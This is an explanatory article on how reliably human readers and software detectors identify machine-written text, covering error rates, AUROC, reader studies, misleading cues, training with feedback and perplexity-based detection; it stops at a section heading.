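# How reliably people and software can tell that a text was written by a machine

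## What readers and detectors are asked to decide, and how their errors are counted

Detecting machine-written text means judging whether a language model, rather than a person, produced a piece of writing. Universities try to detect it in essays, and online platforms in reviews, posts and comments. The problem existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it became an everyday one afterward.

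A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The train was late because of" it might give "the" a probability of 0.35, "a" 0.2, "snow" 0.06 and "elephants" almost 0. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the text ends. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call the drawing step sampling in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The finished text has no label showing its origin, so anyone trying to determine where it came from often has only the words as evidence.

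Human readers and three kinds of software try to tell machine text from human text. Readers rely on their own sense of how people and machines write. Statistical tests measure some property of the text, such as how probable its words are according to a language model, and compare the result with what is normal for human writing. Trained classifiers are neural networks that have learned the difference from large collections of texts labelled as human or machine. Watermark detectors test for a pattern that the model's owner deliberately put into the word choices. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the owner changes only the sampling step. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses the same three software categories, which are standard in the literature.

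### What "written by AI" can mean

The question "is this AI?" combines several questions. A student may submit an essay that a chatbot wrote from the assignment title. Another reworks a chatbot's essay by hand. Another writes the essay and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar or rephrase clumsy parts. Some students get an argument and an outline from the chatbot, then write every sentence themselves.

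Writing that mixes human and AI work is common. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates from December 2025. For assessed work, 12% had at some point put AI-generated text straight in, 25% had generated text and edited it before using it, and 39% had used AI to structure their thoughts. Asked about AI use for any purpose, 37% said they had used it that academic year to enhance or edit their writing. The pattern is similar outside universities. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, cite a finding by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to modify the user's own text. Most detection research started from the less common case, in which the AI writes from scratch.

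*D2C-Routing* (2026) sorts mixed texts by who supplied the content and who supplied the wording, using a two-by-two scheme from an earlier dataset. A student's draft that a chatbot has polished has human content in machine wording. An essay that a chatbot planned and a student wrote out has machine content in human wording, so a detector that responds only to wording cannot detect the chatbot's contribution. An essay that a chatbot wrote and a student reworked is harder to place, because its wording becomes more human as the student rewrites more of it.

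Other researchers treat AI involvement as a matter of degree. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) use the edit ratio, which is the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the human draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. If a model replaces 50 words in a 500-word essay, the ratio is 0.1. A teacher cannot calculate this without the original draft. Shan, Lee and Hao also found that editing and generation leave different traces in the style, so a heavily edited text is not simply a weaker version of a generated one.

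It also matters whether the machine's words can be separated from the person's, even in principle. Thai and colleagues (three of the paper's four authors work at the detector company Pangram) distinguish two cases. When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can try to find the boundary between them. When a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence has the person's idea in the model's words, so the question of which sentences are AI-written has no right answer.

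### Authorship and rule-breaking

None of these distinctions settles whether somebody did something wrong. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) separates how a text was produced from whether that was acceptable. How it was produced is a fact: for each word, a person typed it, a model produced it, or both contributed. Whether that was acceptable depends on a rule, and the same text can pass one rule and fail another.

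Suppose a chatbot wrote 30% of the words in a student's essay, but only to polish the student's own sentences. This would break the rules of a course that bans AI outright. It would be acceptable in a course that objects only when a machine wrote most of the text, and in one that allows polishing but forbids borrowed ideas. If the chatbot's 30% instead included the essay's main argument, the second course would still accept the essay, but the third would not. A detector could give the same output for both versions.

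Students do not agree on the rule either. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 43% thought it acceptable in assessed work to use AI to structure their thoughts, 23% to generate text and then edit it, and 15% to include generated text directly.

The same detector can have different error rates on the same sentences, depending on the rule used to label them. Dycke and colleagues collected texts from 99 people who wrote with logged help from language models, and ran the commercial detector GPTZero on them. When the researchers labelled every mostly AI-written sentence as AI, GPTZero got 18% of the human-labelled sentences wrong. They then relabelled as human the AI sentences for which the writer had asked only for language polishing, and the figure rose to 54%. Both figures count it as an error when GPTZero gave no verdict.

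### Counting the errors

Most detectors give each text a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text as machine-written. In an invented example, a detector scores twenty texts from 0 to 100. People wrote ten of them, and a language model wrote the other ten.

- Human-written: 3, 8, 12, 15, 21, 28, 34, 42, 55, 91
- Machine-written: 38, 47, 61, 66, 72, 78, 83, 88, 94, 97

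With the threshold at 60, the detector flags one human text, the one that scored 91. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly calls machine-written, is 10%. It fails to flag the machine texts that scored 38 and 47, so its false negative rate, the share of machine-written texts that it misses, is 20%. The detection rate is the remainder, the 80% of machine-written texts that it does flag. Other thresholds give other results:

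| Threshold | Human texts flagged (false positive rate) | Machine texts missed (false negative rate) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100% |
| 60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 80% |
| 92 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 20% |

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, give the definitions in symbols. Write *s* for the score, τ for the threshold, and *y* = 1 for a machine text and *y* = 0 for a human one. Then

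FPR(τ) = Pr[*s* ≥ τ | *y* = 0] and FNR(τ) = Pr[*s* < τ | *y* = 1].

Raising the threshold τ can never increase the false positive rate or reduce the false negative rate. Only a better detector or an easier set of texts can lower both. The best threshold therefore depends on which error is worse. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, accepts missing some machine text to avoid wrongly flagging human writing. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026) that the company tests to keep false positives under 1% and does not report AI writing below 20% of a document.

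A detector's score is easy to misread. Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the document a machine wrote. Other products report something closer to a confidence score, which still isn't the probability that a machine wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold at which each detector best separated human from machine passages. For the commercial detector Pangram, it was 0.0077 on Amazon reviews and 1.0000 on excerpts from novels, so the same score can lead to opposite verdicts in the two genres. The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts in the pool.

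### Why "95% accurate" says little

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the invented example, the thresholds of 35 and 60 both give 17 correct verdicts out of 20, or 85%, but the lower threshold produces false accusations against three human writers and the higher one against one.

A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy likewise combines two kinds of error. On a test with 100 human and 100 machine texts, a detector scores 95% if it catches every machine text but wrongly flags ten human texts, or if it flags no human texts but misses ten machine texts. The difference would matter a great deal to a university choosing a detector.

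Accuracy also depends on the proportion of machine-written texts in the test. If 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a program that labels every essay human is 95% accurate but detects none of the machine-written ones. *Glimpse* (2024) therefore uses accuracy only for tests with equal numbers of human and machine texts.

### AUROC, and what it hides at a 1% false positive rate

Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

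The invented scores make 100 pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text with a score of 38 outscores seven of the human texts, and the one with 47 outscores eight. The six with scores from 61 to 88 outscore nine each, and the top two outscore all ten. The machine text has the higher score in 7 + 8 + 54 + 20 = 89 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Even with this fairly high AUROC, avoiding any false accusations on these texts requires a threshold above 91, where the detector catches only two of the ten machine texts.

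A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) tested seven freely available detectors on seven kinds of writing, with machine texts from GPT-4o and three small open models. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Over the whole collection, LogRank had an AUROC of 0.78 and Binoculars 0.85, but at a 1% false positive rate LogRank caught 9% of the machine texts and Binoculars 58%. These percentages apply to those detectors in 2024, but a similar gap between the two measures can occur for any detector because of how they are calculated.

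Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of machine texts at a low false positive rate. Suppose each scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. The first scores two human texts above everything else and the other 98 below every machine text. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches no machine texts, because the threshold has to sit between the two top-scoring human texts. The second scores two machine texts below everything else and the other 98 above every human text. Its AUROC is also 0.98, but it catches 98% of machine texts without flagging any human text. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) makes the same point about detectors with an AUROC of 0.99.

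This happens because AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false positive rate, from 0 to 100%, and gives each the same weight. Half of the weight therefore goes to settings at which the detector would flag more than half of all human writers, which nobody would use. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a version in which the weight halves with every five percentage points of false positives. A simpler remedy, which *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) borrows from computer security, is to report the detection rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas turn this into a procedure in which an institution first decides what share of human writers it is prepared to accuse wrongly, then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that cap, and then compares how much machine text each detector misses.

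A detector's false positive rate depends partly on whether it is counted by document or by sentence. In 2023, Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gave Turnitin's detector a rate of under 1% for whole documents in which it found at least 20% AI writing, and about 4% for single sentences.

Some detectors also give verdicts that are neither yes nor no. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, two of which sometimes answer "Mixed". On machine texts that imitated a particular author, Pangram's false negative rate was 10.1% when the researchers counted "Mixed" as a miss and 6.1% when they counted it as a correct detection.

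Sample size also limits how low an error rate a test can establish. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. If the passages were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would still get that result about one time in twenty. They are not quite independent, since 99 authors wrote five passages each. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human text in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 independent human texts with none flagged.

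## How well people recognise machine-written text

Dozens of experiments have tested whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing, and their results vary widely. In most of them, readers are right between 50% and 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a few, they are right about 90% of the time, and one panel of five readers made a single mistake in 300 articles. Differences in the readers, texts and tasks explain much of this variation.

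### Readers who barely beat guessing

The best-known experiments in which people did poorly at recognising machine-written text ran before ChatGPT existed. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six of them, with 4,600 participants in all. Participants read short self-descriptions, of the kind people post on Airbnb, dating sites and freelance job sites, and said which ones they thought AI had produced. Half were real, and the other half came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models that the researchers had trained further on tens of thousands of real profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Some were offered a $3 bonus for nine right answers out of twelve, and others were told after each answer whether it was right, but neither group did better.

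Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reached the same conclusion about news. Their 1,054 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate whether a machine or a person had written each news fragment. Average ratings for the six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, all fell between 44 and 55, and the human fragments scored about the same. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the fragments came from machines, which left few human texts for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is just over two each, but the paper gives five as the minimum.

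University lecturers have done slightly better. In a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, included in Ramos's (2026) systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 63 lecturers judged excerpts resembling German academic theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts but also labelled 36% of the human ones as AI, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to say "AI" about a machine text as about a human one.

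Ramos's review covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17 of them the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could do better. Of 24 results on text, only two had a confidence interval entirely above 50%. This count makes readers look somewhat worse than they are, because Ramos calculated each interval from the number of readers rather than the number of judgments they made. For example, two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two readers the interval would not be entirely above 50% even for a perfect score.

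In most of these experiments the readers knew that some of the texts might come from a machine, but exam markers often have no such warning. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted wholly AI-written answers to the exams of five modules of a UK psychology degree without the markers' knowledge. The markers failed to detect 94% of them, and gave them grades half a grade boundary higher on average than those of real students. This detection rate measures how often markers become suspicious in the first place, so it can be far lower than their accuracy in a laboratory. A small study in Ramos's review, in which 21 women chatted with a person or a chatbot, shows how much a warning can matter. The women were right 85% of the time when they knew that their partner might be a machine, and 52%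 of the time when they did not.

### Readers who are right about nine times in ten

The most impressive results come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers collected 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the articles one at a time, in five batches of 60, without knowing that they came in pairs. For each article, they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation. Nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

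Nine people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. The four who never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. The other five, who often used language models for writing tasks, flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones.

These five experts, as Russell and colleagues call them, then read four more batches of articles. The machine articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, o1-Pro (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers), and o1-Pro with instructions to sound human. To write those instructions, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to produce articles that would get past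 a reader who was following it. The table shows the percentage of machine articles that each expert flagged, followed in brackets by the percentage of human articles that the expert wrongly flagged.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanized | All 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) | 97 (7) |
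| Expert 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) | 88 (12) |
| Expert 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) | 59 (2) |
| Expert 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (6) |
| Expert 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (1) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 99 (0) |

The panel's majority verdict was right for 299 of the 300 articles and wrong for one written by o1-Pro. Paraphrasing barely affected the readers' accuracy, and the panel caught every humanized article. It also mislabelled none of the 150 human-written articles, though with a sample of that size its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

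Individual experts were less reliable than the panel. On average, an expert caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. Expert 3 caught only 17% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Expert 2 wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 in the last batch.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of texts in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* Nineteen readers judged almost 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. The readers were native speakers with experience in language technology, from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. The researchers left out lay readers because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. Readers scored 100% on Russian news and 99.8% on English peer reviews,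 but 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on Arabic tweets. Most tasks had only one reader.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One student judged 120 introductions to linguistics articles, half of them the published originals and half written by Claude. The student had first studied a guide to how such introductions are organised and a summary of how the machine versions tended to differ. The student judged 108 correctly (90%), missing six machine introductions and wrongly flagging six human ones. For half of the machine introductions, the researchers had given Claude a similar guide, which made them more rigid and probably easier to recognise. The student caught all 30 of these, and 24 of the 30 that Claude wrote from an ordinary prompt.

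### What explains the gap

Familiarity with machine writing is the best-supported explanation for why some people recognise it better than others. In Russell and colleagues' first batch, everyone read the same 60 articles under the same conditions, so only differences between the readers can explain why the false positive rate was 3% for experts and 52% for non-experts. But there were only nine readers, and the researchers recruited four of the experts because their backgrounds resembled that of a fifth who had already done almost perfectly. The experts also used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, so general skill with prose may have helped them too.

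Using chatbots often is not enough to make people good at recognising machine text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages continued the same Czech text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o, and participants had to say which was human. The published version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, reports that people who used language models more often did no better than the others. The Czech survey asked about any use of language models, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts used them for writing, and the reader whose success led to the recruitment of the others edited machine text every day. People may learn the skill by repeatedly seeing how a model phrases things and having to fix it.

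Short texts are harder to recognise, though length matters less than familiarity. Jakesch and colleagues' profiles had between 30 and 90 words, and participants in the dating and professional experiments spent a median of 14 seconds on each. Wang and colleagues attribute their readers' poor results on tweets partly to the shortness of the texts. But in a study Ramos reviews, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read academic manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly only 54% of the time.

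Genre also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues' readers had trouble with Wikipedia articles, tweets and summaries, but little trouble with news, student essays, peer reviews and answers to questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. But some readers fail on a genre that others find easy. In another study from Ramos's review, 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-old students and were right 49.9% of the time, while Wang and colleagues' readers scored 97% and 98% on Chinese student essays.

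Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone, because the reader can compare them. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used both formats and found higher accuracy with pairs. The 87.6% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' study comes mostly from pairs. In the two tasks where readers saw one text at a time, they scored 50.1% on 900 Arabic tweets and 80% on 300 Russian academic summaries, or about 58% over the 1,200 texts. That is close to the results for lay readers, although tweets and summaries are also hard genres. Russell and colleagues' experts, however, were highly accurate when judging single articles. Readers also scored 97% in one of the Chinese essay tasks, where either essay in a pair could come from a person or a machine, so identifying one didn't reveal the source of the other.

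Taking a majority vote among several readers helps much only if each reader is already accurate. If five readers each have a 90% chance of being right about a text, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, the majority will be right only 59% of the time. The readers also need to make different mistakes. One of Russell and colleagues' experts watched for typical AI names, and another for how natural the quotations sounded. When o1-Pro's informal style misled Expert 3, the others outvoted that reader. Jakesch and colleagues found that lay readers were no more accurate than chance but agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so their mistakes were partly shared. Adding more such readers would not cancel out those shared mistakes.

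The prompt can affect how well people recognise machine-written text more than the choice of model does. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same Italian reader identified news articles by GPT-4o 100% of the time and those by Anita, a much smaller model adapted to Italian, 88% of the time. In Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to spot than the small Qwen2. Wang and colleagues also asked their readers to write new prompts telling the models to avoid whatever had given them away, such as bullet points and vague statements. When the same readers judged the new texts from 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Russell and colleagues' instructions to o1-Pro had a similar effect on individual experts, who caught an average of 74% of the humanized articles, compared with 93% in the first batch, although the panel as a whole still caught all the humanized articles.

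Instructions to a chatbot can remove people's ability to recognise it in live conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had participants decide which of two partners was the human. With suitable prompts, three AI systems passed as the human at least half of the time. Jakesch and colleagues' results may have a similar cause, since their models had learned to write directly from real profiles. Chatbots have a recognisable style unless told to change it, and the successful readers had probably learned to recognise that style.

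### Cues that help and cues that mislead

Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a profile was machine-written with those that actually distinguished machine-written profiles. For selected features, the table shows the change in the odds that readers suspected a profile (first column of numbers) and that a machine wrote it (second column).

| Feature of the profile | Odds that a reader suspects AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
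|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 11% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical mistakes | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Unusual word pairs | 4% higher | 33% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |

Participants were right to be suspicious of nonsense and repetition, but gave repetition too little weight. A rule that counted a profile as AI when at least a third of a separate group of raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants. Participants did worse because they also relied on misleading cues. They took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI, although people made more of them. This habit would also lead them to suspect people writing in a second language. They took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, but machines used both as much as people did.

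The researchers then exploited these habits by training software to predict which profiles participants would take for human, and used it to select the most convincing machine profiles. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. First-person language also influenced participants in *A moral Turing test*, where people judged moral arguments edited to sound more human. They still recognised the machine's arguments more often than they would have by guessing.

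The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study made similar mistakes. They treated any fancy or uncommon word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew that professional writers make more small errors than language models. They also looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", rather than difficult words in general. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, and quotations in 22%. Typical signs of AI were "not only ... but also" sentences, examples always in threes, and vaguely optimistic endings. The experts also noticed when everyone quoted in an article spoke in the same polished way.

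Most of the experts missed some very specific cues. Either "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones, but only one expert noticed typical AI names. Cues like this apply to only one generation of models, and o1-Pro preferred the names of real people. Vocabulary was also less useful for recognising o1-Pro's articles. Experts mentioned it in 57% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and 42% for the humanized ones, where the researchers had told the model to avoid typical AI words.

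Even vocabulary, the experts' best cue, could mislead them. When they wrongly judged a human-written article to be machine-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Expert 3, who did badly on o1-Pro's articles, took contractions and slang as evidence of a human writer, but o1-Pro uses both.

Wang and colleagues' readers found that human texts were more concrete, with specific names, numbers, dates and places, and varied more in length, structure and emotion. Machine texts in languages such as Arabic, Japanese and Hindi lacked cultural and religious detail, and non-English machine texts sometimes contained stray English. Machine texts also often had bullet points and formatting symbols, while the human texts were plain blocks of text, perhaps because of how the original collectors had stored them. Anyone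 who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay can easily delete the formatting, so a score that depends on it overstates how well readers would do on a submitted essay.

Sadallah and colleagues' student relied mainly on the structure of the argument, naming it as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and the writing style for only 15. Human authors often skipped a step that textbooks recommend, such as pointing out a gap in earlier research, or returned to earlier research after announcing their own study. The models' introductions used more of the recommended steps, on average six or seven out of ten compared with about five in the originals, and the order of the steps varied less from one introduction to another. This cue may be harder to remove, because light paraphrasing changes the words but not the order of the argument. However, the evidence for it comes from one reader and one academic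 field.

### Whether feedback teaches the skill

In a Czech experiment, Milička and colleagues tested whether people get better at recognising machine-written text when they are told the right answers. They randomly split the 254 participants into two groups. One group saw the right answer after each pair of texts, and the other saw only a total at the end. The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the group without it 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each further pair. The group without feedback did not improve, and several of its participants were wrong most of the time, probably because they stuck to a bad rule that nobody corrected.

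Participants tended to assume that a person had written the passage that was easier to read, but they found the AI passage easier in about 70% of the pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. The group without feedback also expected machine prose to be formal and static, which made them more accurate when GPT-4o's passage fitted that stereotype and less accurate when it did not.

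*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) found that practice taught people almost nothing. The study collected 9,164 judgments from 214 people, about 43 each, on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. Accuracy was around 59%. Participants improved with practice, but the effect was only 0.1% to 0.2%, which the paper calls practically negligible. The Czech group without feedback did not improve with practice either, so the two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. People can learn to recognise AI writing if they are told immediately which answers were wrong, but not just by reading more texts.

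Feedback doesn't always help. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants who were told the right answer after every profile scored 51.2%. They saw only twelve short profiles, with no second text for comparison. The models had also been trained on the same kind of profile, so the answers may have taught participants little. Milička and colleagues' participants saw 17 pairs of texts, each with a human version next to one by GPT-4o, so they could look for a single model's habits. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which the only method with a significant effect was training with labelled examples and explanations.

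The gains in the Czech experiment were real but modest. After feedback, readers still got one pair in three wrong, compared with one in two for guessing. None of them had nearly as much experience as someone who edits machine text every day. The results also come from one session, so they do not show how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to a different model.

### What a reader's confidence is worth

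Confidence is a very poor guide to accuracy for readers who have never tested their judgment. In the Czech group without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and participants were right less than half the time when they chose the highest of the seven confidence levels. Participants who got feedback were no more confident on average, but they were most accurate when they felt most sure.

Russell and colleagues found the same overconfidence in their inexperienced readers. The four who scored near chance rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, while the experts, who were right about 95% of the time on the same articles, averaged 4.39. A colleague's confidence therefore isn't a good guide to their skill at spotting ChatGPT's writing. The experts were less confident when the task was harder. Their average fell to 4.21 for o1-Pro, and they gave 15% of their verdicts in the humanized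 batch the lowest confidence rating.

Milička and colleagues describe a study in which novice and experienced teachers tried to tell essays by learners of English from machine-written ones. Both groups were too sure of their verdicts. The novices generally could not tell the essays apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better when the essays were good, but failed when the essays were weak, perhaps because they didn't expect a language model to write badly.

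A reader's record on texts of known origin shows their accuracy better than their confidence does, especially if the texts are recent and of the kind they have to judge. But good results on one model don't guarantee good results on the next. Expert 3 caught every Claude article and 93% of the paraphrased ones, then missed all the humanized ones.

### What carries over to teachers and moderators

The experts in these studies are a small and unusual group. Wang and colleagues say that their results may not apply to lay readers. Russell and colleagues tested five freelancers on polished journalism in American English, and make no claim about other kinds of writing. Studies of people who teach or assess applicants are a better guide to how accurate an ordinary marker would be, and most have found much lower accuracy: 57% and 64% for Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers, 49.9% for the trainee teachers,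 and 56% for 17 members of a medical school's admissions committee. The two physical therapy raters are an exception, so some assessors can probably recognise machine-written text, but a university would have to test them to find out which ones.

Even an expert's error rate would cause trouble for somebody who marks a lot of essays. Russell and colleagues' experts wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of human articles, with an average of 5.6%. A teacher with that average rate would suspect five or six of every 100 honest students. A teacher may do better by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, which the experts could not do because their articles were anonymous.

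A panel of five experienced readers could be practical for a few serious cases, and its members can explain their reasons, which most software can't. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel costs about $10 per article of under 1,000 words. They say this can't work for forum moderation because the volume is far too high.

Moderators also have a harder task because they judge short posts, quickly and in large numbers. In Ramos's review, 565 people judging whether social media accounts were bots scored close to chance, and 151 consumers recognised fake restaurant reviews 53.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues' Arabic reader, a specialist, scored at chance on tweets. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake. Inconsistencies in their data make the exact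 numbers doubtful, but a moderator who reads hundreds of posts a day would read far more than 30.

Nearly all of these results concern text that a model wrote from scratch, while students more often use AI to edit or plan their work. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested readers on writing that people had produced with AI help. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work using the same chatbot, and about half were warned that a detector would scan the result. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked them to choose the one "written by a human", without telling them that both writers had used AI. Over 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, a small preference but too consistent to be luck. The two groups did not differ on any feature Tabach measured, including how much their text overlapped with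 the chatbot's, so the judges were responding to something in the writing other than the amount of AI text.

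## Detectors that measure word probability and writing style

Experienced readers often recognise machine text by its predictable wording and regular style, and software can measure both. Some detectors use the probabilities a language model assigns to a text's words. Others measure features of style, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. Probability detectors need labelled texts only to set a threshold, while style detectors can be trained on a few thousand labelled texts.

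### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text that already exists, just as it does when it writes one. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a single number. For a text of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

PPL = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(−1/*L*).

Suppose a text has five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so the text's perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.01, or about 2.5. On average, predicting each token was as hard as choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. If the fourth token had a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would be about 6.3.

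Researchers usually work with the logarithm:

log PPL = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L).

The "surprise" of a token is −log *p*, so log perplexity is the average surprise per token. It is 0.92 for the first version of the example and 1.84 for the second. Language models mostly pick tokens that other language models also rate as probable, while people pick unlikely words more often. The simplest probability test therefore flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

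Burstiness measures how much a text's predictability varies from sentence to sentence. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes it as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. If four sentences have perplexities of 20, 22, 18 and 20, the standard deviation is 1.4. With perplexities of 8, 35, 12 and 25, the average is still 20 but the standard deviation is 10.7. The second pattern is supposed to be more typical of people, who mix plain sentences with odd ones.

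Perplexity and burstiness became famous through GPTZero, which drew half a million users in its first week in January 2023, according to Tian in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company dropped both measures in autumn 2023 and moved to a neural network, although Epoch AI's 2026 test still describes GPTZero as relying on them. "Burstiness" also has no settled meaning. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) defines it as the variance of sentence lengths, while Shan and colleagues use it for a measure of how unevenly a text repeats its words.

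### Why low perplexity is weak evidence

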